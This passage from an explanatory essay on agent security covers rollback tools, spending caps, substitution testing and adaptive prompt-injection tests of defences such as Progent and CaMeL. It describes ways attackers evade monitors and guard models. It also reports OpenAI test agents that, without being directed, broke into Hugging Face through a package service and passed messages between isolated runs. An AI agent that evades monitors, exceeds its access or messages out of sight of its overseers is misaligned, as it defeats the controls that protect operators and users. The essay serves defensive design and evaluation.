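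Some of the fraud may have moved to payments sent abroad, which the reimbursement rules don't cover. Losses from these scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. A company that caps its agent's refunds should likewise check whether the agent can give away the same value in gift cards or store credit.

The UK rule applies only to sterling payments within the country, and larger businesses can agree with their banks to opt out. But any company can hold its own payments. Arup's employee made 15 transfers over about a week. If the company had held each one for four business days, it could have cancelled any made in the four business days before the employee checked with head office.

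### Undoing what an agent has done

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that people can often judge an agent's work more easily after it is done than before. Reviewing work afterwards is safe only if the user can reverse a bad result, so their software offered two kinds of undo.

With reversal, a language model writes a second command that cancels the first, such as deleting a message it has just posted. With versioning, the software keeps the earlier state of a database or folder and makes the change final only when the user approves. Versioning guarantees a return to the earlier state, but other people may have to wait to use the database. Reversal avoids the wait but relies on the model to write the right command. GoEX can test that command in an isolated container first, and it records which reversals worked, so the model should be wrong "at most once".

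Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. For these, GoEX falls back on what Patil and colleagues call damage confinement, which mostly means withholding permission. They were thinking mainly of an unreliable model, not a determined attacker. A shop might tolerate one wrong reversal caused by an honest mistake, but an attacker can trigger one when it would be expensive. The model that writes the reversal may also have read the attacker's message.

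Later systems have extended undo to longer jobs. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM (2025) prepares a compensating action for each step of a plan and runs these in reverse order if something fails, as a travel agent might cancel a hotel and then the flight. STRATUS has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of completed actions and can reverse them. Other systems restore saved copies of the agent's surroundings. Examples in *Safe to Resume?* (2026) include DeltaBox, which quickly restores files and running programs, and AgentRewind, which also restores the agent's context. Planarian combines the two approaches, using saved copies for local changes and compensating actions for remote ones. Compensating actions have to exist and succeed, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, and a hotel, for example, may refuse to cancel a booking.

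Rollback mechanisms are still rare. *Always-On Agents* found one in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. Undo features may also cover less than users expect. Claude Code can return files to an earlier state, but Anthropic warns that this feature doesn't track files changed by shell commands. The version for developers has the same limit, and Anthropic notes that it also ignores edits by subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a job. An attacker who can influence how the agent changes a file may therefore be able to make it use a method that the undo feature doesn't track.

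Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

- someone has recorded that state in full;
- whoever took the action can write the old state back without another person's help;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Researchers sorted 536 tools that agents can use through MCP into five classes. Of the 203 tools that do more than read data, their draft labels put 115 in the least reversible class. These labels may overstate how reversible the tools are. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, 67 of the 148 ratings put the tool in a less reversible class than the draft had, and only six put it in a more reversible one.

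Undoing an action can also destroy legitimate work. In one test, restoring a saved copy of a file erased what another person had added since. Merging the two versions worked when the changes were in different paragraphs, but someone still had to choose between overlapping changes.

Holding an action back can be safer than reversing it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent work on a private copy of its files and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. Before anything becomes final, the system checks the whole task together. It then either applies the changes and sends the messages, or discards them all.

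A check on the whole task can catch problems that separate checks miss. In one example, an agent reads logs, summarises them and prepares a Slack message. Each step is routine, but the message draws on logs that contain a secret key. In another, a clean-up command would delete files only from a folder where the agent is allowed to delete them, but Cordon stops it because the number of files exceeds a limit. This kind of limit caps damage without anyone having to express it in money.

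An undefended agent carried out the harmful action in all 45 of the team's risky test workflows. Stand-ins for existing defences prevented the action in 14 workflows, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. The team built these workflows around the risks that Cordon looks for, so the result is limited evidence of how well it would stop attackers who adapt to it. Some jobs also can't wait for a final check, for example when the agent needs the reply to an email before it can continue.

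### Restored agents and withdrawn credentials

Returning an agent to an earlier state can make matters worse. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied agents restored from a saved checkpoint after a crash. If an agent made a payment after the checkpoint, the restored agent has no memory of it and may pay again. A bank would normally recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but a language model tends to rewrite the request with a new number. In tests with a simulated bank, all ten restores led to a duplicate payment. A company therefore has to keep its record of payments outside the agent.

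Restoring an agent may also restore a single-use approval that it has already used. A service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it both times the team tried, while a service that kept a list of used approvals refused it.

Withdrawing a credential after an attack depends on the same kind of list. The service that accepts the credential has to start refusing it, because a backup or the attacker may still have a copy after it is deleted from the agent's memory. Staff can easily get this wrong under pressure, as Cline's did when they deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one working. After withdrawing a credential, staff should try it to confirm that it fails. If each agent has its own credential, staff are less likely to confuse them and can shut out one agent without stopping the others. A credential that expires after an hour also limits the damage when nobody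 notices the theft.

### A shop's refund agent

In this made-up example, a shop's agent reads customers' messages and grants refunds. On an ordinary day it makes 300 refunds of $40 each, or $12,000 in all. Attackers also send the agent 2,000 messages a day, and 1% of these fool it.

At first, the agent's refund tool can pay up to $500 to any card. The expected loss is 2,000 × 1% × $500, or $10,000 a day, and the worst-case harm is 2,000 × $500, or $1,000,000 a day.

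The same average loss can arrive steadily or all at once. If the attackers write 2,000 different messages each day, about 20 might succeed daily. But they could send one message 2,000 times, and if it works once, it will probably work nearly every time. A shop that loses $1,000,000 on one day in a hundred and nothing on the others has the same average loss of $10,000 a day, but it may go bankrupt on the first bad day.

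**Refunds tied to orders.** The shop changes the tool so that it refunds only the price paid, once per order, to the card used for the purchase. If all 2,000 messages concern real $40 orders, the shop can lose at most $80,000 a day, and the expected loss falls to $800. Attackers who want to profit now have to buy something first, and they gain free goods rather than cash. The tool has to check the shop's own records to enforce the limit of one refund per order, because an agent restored after a crash may have lost its record of the first refund.

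This limit still depends on what people have bought. If the attackers could find 2,000 orders of $500 each, the worst case would be $1,000,000 again.

The shop next limits automatic refunds to $18,000 a day, 50% more than its usual daily total. The limit has no effect on a day when 1% of the attacks succeed, because refunds come to only $12,800, but it holds the total to $18,000 even if every attack succeeds.

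The ceiling makes some honest customers wait for their money. On that day, requests total $92,000, but the ceiling allows only $18,000. If the honest requests are evenly mixed with the others, only about 59 of the 300 honest customers get their money on time, and none do if the attackers send all their messages just after midnight. Someone who only wants to annoy the shop could trigger the ceiling on purpose. A limit for each customer, like the one in OpenAI's comparison with customer-service workers, would make this harder, though attackers can open many accounts.

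Patient attackers can also stay below the daily ceiling. Ordinary refunds leave $6,000 a day beneath it, or $180,000 over 30 days. A monthly ceiling would reduce this. Ordinary refunds come to $360,000 in 30 days, so a ceiling of $396,000 would leave the attackers at most $36,000. The shop will need to raise both ceilings after Christmas, when people return presents, and a person rather than the agent should do that.

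Finally, the shop waits 24 hours before it sends each refund. If staff see that the agent has approved 450 refunds instead of the usual 300, they can stop the payments and use the log to sort the honest requests from the rest. If nobody notices in time, the hold only delays the loss by a day.

If the ceiling is *C* a day, the hold lasts *H* days and staff discover an attack after *T* days, the shop can lose at most *C* × (*T* − *H*), or nothing if *T* is no longer than *H*. An attack that goes unnoticed for three days costs up to $36,000 with the hold and $54,000 without it. The hold is therefore worth having only if someone checks the figures every day.

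| Design | Expected loss a day, if 20 attacks succeed | Loss a day if every attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $500 to any card | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Price paid, once per order, to the original card | $800 | $80,000 |
| The same with a ceiling of $18,000 a day | $800 | $18,000 |
| The same with a 24-hour hold as well | $0 if staff notice in time, otherwise $800 | $0 if staff notice in time, otherwise $18,000 |

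The shop should judge its design by the last column, because one new message could raise attackers' success rate from 1% to nearly 100% overnight. With the original tool, a better model that only one attack in a thousand could fool would have cut the expected loss to $1,000 a day, almost as low as in the second row, but the shop could still have lost $1,000,000 in a day. With the ceiling, it can lose at most $18,000 a day, whichever model it uses.

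Even if 2,000 attacks are unlikely to all succeed in one day, the shop needs to be able to afford the loss if they do. That loss would be $18,000, which equals a day and a half of ordinary refunds.

### Why caps don't protect secrets

Unlike a refund, the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger can't be undone. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate disclosure to outsiders in their least reversible class, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. A daily limit on disclosures helps a little with large collections of data, since losing 50 addresses is less bad than losing 50,000. It doesn't protect a single secret, such as a merger plan, because the first disclosure causes all the harm.

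Owners can partly undo the theft of passwords and keys by replacing them, which makes the stolen ones useless. They can't do this with information such as a medical history.

The designer therefore has to keep the secret from the component. The refund agent needs to know what a customer bought and whether it arrived. It doesn't need the card number, because the refund tool can look up the original card. Patil and colleagues proposed a similar design for credentials, in which the model sees only a dummy key. An attacker who completely deceives that model can get it to reveal only the dummy.

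Some agents do need confidential data to do their work, but the designer can restrict how they send data out once they have read any. Waghmare and Sufi tried such a rule on recordings of agents that ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. After an agent had read any data, the rule required approval for every tool that could send data out, including tools for visiting websites, unless the destination was on an approved list.

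The rule would have required approval for the harmful action in all 29 attacks where the team could identify one. A simpler rule that treated web visits as harmless reading would have done so in only 18. The stricter rule added very little work, with 1,904 approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. But under either rule the user would have to answer about three requests for every two tasks, and a user who approves a harmful one can't undo the leak of the secret.

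## Testing the design as if a component had been deceived

The shop's losses stay below $18,000 a day only if the refund tool enforces the ceiling. A tester can check this by disconnecting the language model and sending the tool 2,000 refund requests directly, as a completely deceived agent might. If the tool pays out more than $18,000, the ceiling doesn't work, even if people rarely fool the model.

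### Replacing one component at a time

A tester can do the same with any component by replacing its outputs with whatever an attacker would choose, leaving the rest of the system as built, and recording the worst harm that results. The tester then restores that component and repeats the test on each of the others, including those that check other components.

Suppose a company has $2 million in the bank and uses a mail agent to copy the details of each supplier's invoice onto a payment list. A checker with fixed rules holds any payment to an account that isn't on the supplier list, which a clerk keeps up to date. A payment program then pays whatever the checker lets through, up to $50,000 a week.

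| Component replaced | What the tester makes it do | Most a thief can get in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | List invoices payable to the thief | $0 |
| Checker | Approve every payment | $50,000 |
| Clerk | Add the thief's account to the supplier list | $50,000 |
| Payment program | Pay the thief without limit | $2 million |

In the checker's test, the mail agent works normally but can't stop a fraudulent payment, because its job is to copy account numbers and it can't tell a false one from a genuine one. Of the two, only the checker protects the money, so if it approves everything, anyone who sends a convincing invoice gets paid.

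The last row shows that the weekly limit is in the wrong place. If the bank enforced it instead of the payment program, the thief could get only $50,000. The company could also have a second clerk phone the supplier before any change to the list takes effect.

If one message could deceive two components, the tester should replace both at once. The tester should also try sequences of actions. *AGATE* (2026) describes attacks that spread the harm over several steps, such as reading a file, editing a setting and forwarding a message, each of which may be legitimate alone. It also notes that a monitor may receive a proposed tool call but no record of what other programs do as a result. The tester therefore has to check the bank balance, files and network traffic afterwards, as well as the list of blocked calls.

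### A test with 280 harmful actions

*Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) calls this approach "assume-compromise evaluation". Fokou bypassed the agent's model and sent 280 harmful tool calls straight to a checking system. The system combined fixed rules, a trained classifier and a second language model, which could refer difficult cases to a person. With its default settings, it blocked 277 of the harmful calls and none of 50 legitimate ones. With stricter settings, it blocked all 280 harmful calls but also 18 of the legitimate ones.

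Fokou had first tried an ordinary test in which real models read the attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every attack, whether or not the checking system was switched on, so the test couldn't distinguish a protected system from an unprotected one. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, did propose harmful actions in a brief trial, so a company that later switched to a cheaper model might have discovered too late whether its system was protected.

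One of the three calls that got through sent data to a plausible-looking validation address, much like the "compliance validation system" in the email OpenAI published. Another displayed the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and keys.

The result of 277 out of 280 probably overstates how well the system would handle new attacks, because Fokou found gaps during testing and added rules to close them before reporting the results. Fokou also replaced only the agent, not the checkers. With the strict settings, the second model stopped 73 of the 280 calls, so an attacker who also controlled its verdicts might have got up to 73 through.

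That model sees the proposed action but not the conversation, so an attacker could still reach it through the action's details. It has to repeat a random string in its answer to show that it hasn't been hijacked. This check resembles the known-answer detection that Choudhary and colleagues defeated.

### What each number can show

An attack success rate estimates *p* in the expected loss *n* × *p* × *L*, while the substitution test investigates *L*. A company can use the rate to compare models, or to notice that a new version is easier to deceive. But the rate doesn't limit how much harm a deception can do, and it doesn't measure harm that happens without one.

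*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated real incidents with five models. All five caused more harm in the incidents without an attacker than in those with untrusted instructions, such as prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions with untrusted instructions, but caused harm in 26% of the sessions without an attacker. The most harmful cases involved an agent that trusted something its user had installed or had unchecked authority. A substitution test covers these cases too, because it doesn't depend on why the agent takes a harmful action.

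The result can also remain valid when the model changes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* observes that even a thoroughly corrupted model can't send a secret over a network path that the system doesn't provide.

The substitution test can't show how often a deception will happen, and it can miss the worst case. If *Hᵢ*(*o*) is the harm that follows when component *i* produces output *o* and everything else works as built, the worst-case harm is

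*Lᵢ* = max *Hᵢ*(*o*), taken over every possible output *o*.

A tester who tries 280 outputs learns only that *Lᵢ* is at least as large as the worst of them. An upper limit requires an argument about every possible output, which is feasible when the checker is a few lines of ordinary code. *AgentCrypt* (2025) makes such an argument for a security wrapper around a model. Its proof assumes that an adversary controls the random choices the model uses to pick each token, so the guarantee covers the model's worst outputs as well as its typical ones.

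### Why fixed sets of attacks overstate safety

Most published tests of defences still use a fixed set of attacks, usually AgentDojo's. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes by giving an attacking model six rounds to improve its messages against each defended agent. The attacking model could see how often a message succeeded, but not which defence it faced.

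On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard filter stopped every attack in the fixed set but let through 28.0% of the improved ones. For another filter, DataFilter, the attack success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. A fixed set can also make a defence look effective when the model itself is resisting the attacks. With no defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed only 0.3% of the fixed attacks, so almost any defence added to it would have looked effective.

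The results also depended on how precisely users described their tasks. When the request specified an action, such as a change of address, and all its details, attacks got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time. When the user told the agent to do whatever was on a to-do list, attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time. An attacker can add an item to such a list without making it look like an attack. A company whose staff give agents vague requests should measure the attack success rate for those requests separately, because an average over all tasks may hide how high it is.

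Defences that restrict actions did better, and CaMeL was the most effective overall. Progent's attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini was 7.7%, and the improved attacks didn't noticeably raise it. DRIFT's rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. Ma and colleagues point to the model that DRIFT uses at runtime to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task.

*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) found a similar difference in October. When a language model chose the policy, adaptive attacks succeeded in about 10% of banking scenarios and in none of the other three sets of tasks. They never succeeded when the policy was fixed in advance. An attacker who knows a sound fixed policy can still steer the agent among the actions the policy allows, but can't get it to take any others.

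### What an adaptive test of fixed rules must include

Rewording a message doesn't change a rule about account numbers, so an attacker has to find a permitted action that does the damage, get someone to change the rules, or corrupt the information they rely on. A fair test has to try all of these. Drawing on *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, a tester who knows the policy should include:

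- messages that software has optimised against the actual monitor;
- untrusted text disguised as coming from the user or another trusted source, if the system relies on such labels;
- messages that try to persuade a person to approve the action;
- attempts to leak information through side channels;
- attacks that use only actions the policy already permits.

The tester should also record how many legitimate tasks the agent completes, how often it asks for approval and how much the defence adds to its running costs. Otherwise, a system that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

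### The Progent re-test

LaunchSafe Research, whose company develops similar agent-security tools, published a first attempt at such a test in June 2026. It ran Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, both to act as the agent and to write the agent's permissions. The team used the first eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo applications and repeated the experiment three times.

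The adaptive attack targeted the model that writes Progent's permissions. It planted text describing the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step, to try to get the model to add it to the permitted actions.

| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
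| Average success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut the average success rate to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. LaunchSafe suggests this is probably because the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The 2.6% may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

The workspace results don't measure Progent's effect, because the undefended agent also ignored every attack there. In one case it read a calendar entry containing an instruction to forward a security code, ignored the instruction, and listed the user's appointments. Without the workspace results, the averages would be about 39%, 6% and 4%.

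The results varied little between the three runs, but each run used the same tasks with the model's randomness set to zero, so this shows that the experiment is repeatable, not that Progent would do as well on other tasks. The team tried only one adaptive template on one weak model. They didn't use software to optimise the wording, or test an attacker limited to actions that Progent already allowed. *Adaptive Evaluation* concludes that the result is consistent with fixed rules being harder to beat than filters, but doesn't establish that they are.

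Here, Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues had found almost no loss of completed tasks with GPT-4o, so a company should measure these effects with the model it plans to use.

### Progent and CaMeL on less predictable tasks

Even a strong model may complete few tasks under these defences if it can't plan them in advance. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that all require this, covering shopping, GitHub and daily life. They take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and include helpful instructions from third parties, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first.

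With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the results were:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, because it commits to a program before reading the pages that determine what to do next. Progent had trouble choosing permissions from a larger set of tools, and its mistakes accumulated over long tasks until it had blocked almost everything the agent needed. It did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, completing 25% of tasks, but that was less than half of what the same model completed without a defence.

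These figures are better evidence about usefulness than about security. Li and colleagues used a fixed attack and acknowledge that their attacks are weak against newer models. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, so the test doesn't show how the designs would perform when a user could answer. Three of the team had worked on *DRIFT* (2025), which describes its own system as offering the best balance between usefulness and security on this benchmark.

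The low completion rates are a serious problem for anyone who wants a general assistant. They matter less to a company whose agent pays invoices, because its tasks are closer to the predictable ones in AgentDojo. When Ma and colleagues tested Progent on those tasks, it lowered the completion rate by at most 7 percentage points.

### Signs that a design will fail

A reviewer can often find a weakness before running any attack, such as a language model inside the trusted computing base. Even if the model correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker who keeps trying will probably get one through, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* adds that nobody can prove such a model will always enforce a policy correctly. The model can still be useful for sorting requests if fixed rules limit what it can approve.

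The reviewer should also check whether a model wrote or expanded the permissions after reading untrusted text. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, has described attacks in which an agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox. Fogel also said that lists of approved commands had sometimes made attacks easier, because they already included the commands the attacker needed.

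A design is also weak if an action can bypass the monitor. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in internal tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without an outside attacker directing them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct internet connections but let them fetch software packages through a shared service. The agents used that service as a confused deputy, getting it to make other internet requests for them, and also used it to pass messages between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart. A reviewer who checked only the agents' own connections would have missed both routes.

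Finally, two checks may depend on the same channel, so one forged message could deceive both. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that attackers can craft inputs to defeat a model and its guard model together. The reviewer can look for shared channels by tracing the evidence behind each approval to its source.

### What published guidance asks for

Recent guidance generally advises against relying on a model's judgement as the only safeguard. *Design principles*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, states that "the agent itself is not a trust boundary". It tells designers to distrust an agent's memory, messages from other agents and text from users, and to give each agent its own identity and minimal privileges.

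*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends fixed limits outside the agent's reasoning, with classifiers as a supplement. AWS wants people to approve critical actions. The Forum also recommends confirmation for high-stakes actions, but it is more doubtful than AWS, warning that oversight may be an illusion if users just click through the requests.

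OWASP published its list of the top ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. According to Fokou, the list includes goal hijacking, tool misuse and rogue agents, and introduces the principle of "least agency", under which an agent must earn its autonomy. Least agency goes further than least privilege, which limits what an agent can access but not how much it may decide on its own. TS 104 223, from the European standards body ETSI, is broader and sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems.

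In February 2026, the US standards institute, NIST, started an initiative to address agents' identity, security and ability to work together (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on identifying and authorising agents in October. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft NIST report from November, classifies attacks and defines terms for later standards. NIST says the draft focuses on attacks on agents, and NIST is accepting comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

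NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is more practical, with ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. One is to validate and secure the monitors, which comes close to testing the checker as well as the agent. But the document defines a control incident as one that neither the operator nor an attacker directed, so a successful prompt injection wouldn't count. A company that follows only this guidance could therefore overlook deception, just as testing only for prompt injection could miss agents that exceed their authority unprompted. Testers can check the system's limits against both problems by replacing the agent's outputs.

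There is less agreement on how to test. AWS asks for continuous testing, including simulated attacks on multi-agent systems, but its principles don't specify what those simulations should measure. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that many agent-security problems still lack standard benchmarks or adversarial testing methods. Until such standards exist, a buyer who sees a low attack success rate will have to ask how the vendor obtained it.

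### Questions for a review

1. If an attacker chose everything this component does, what is the most the company could lose, and could it afford that?
2. Has anyone tested this by replacing the component's outputs, and done the same for the checkers and the people who approve actions?
3. If every language model in the system approved everything, which limits would still hold?
4. Who or what sets the permissions, and what has it read by then?
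5. Can a shared service, a stored file or another program carry out the action without going through the monitor?
6. Where does each check get its facts, and could the same attacker have written them all?
7. Did the people who tested the defence know its rules and adapt their attacks to them?
8. How many ordinary tasks does the system complete with the defence switched on?
9. How soon would someone notice a deception, and what could they still undo?
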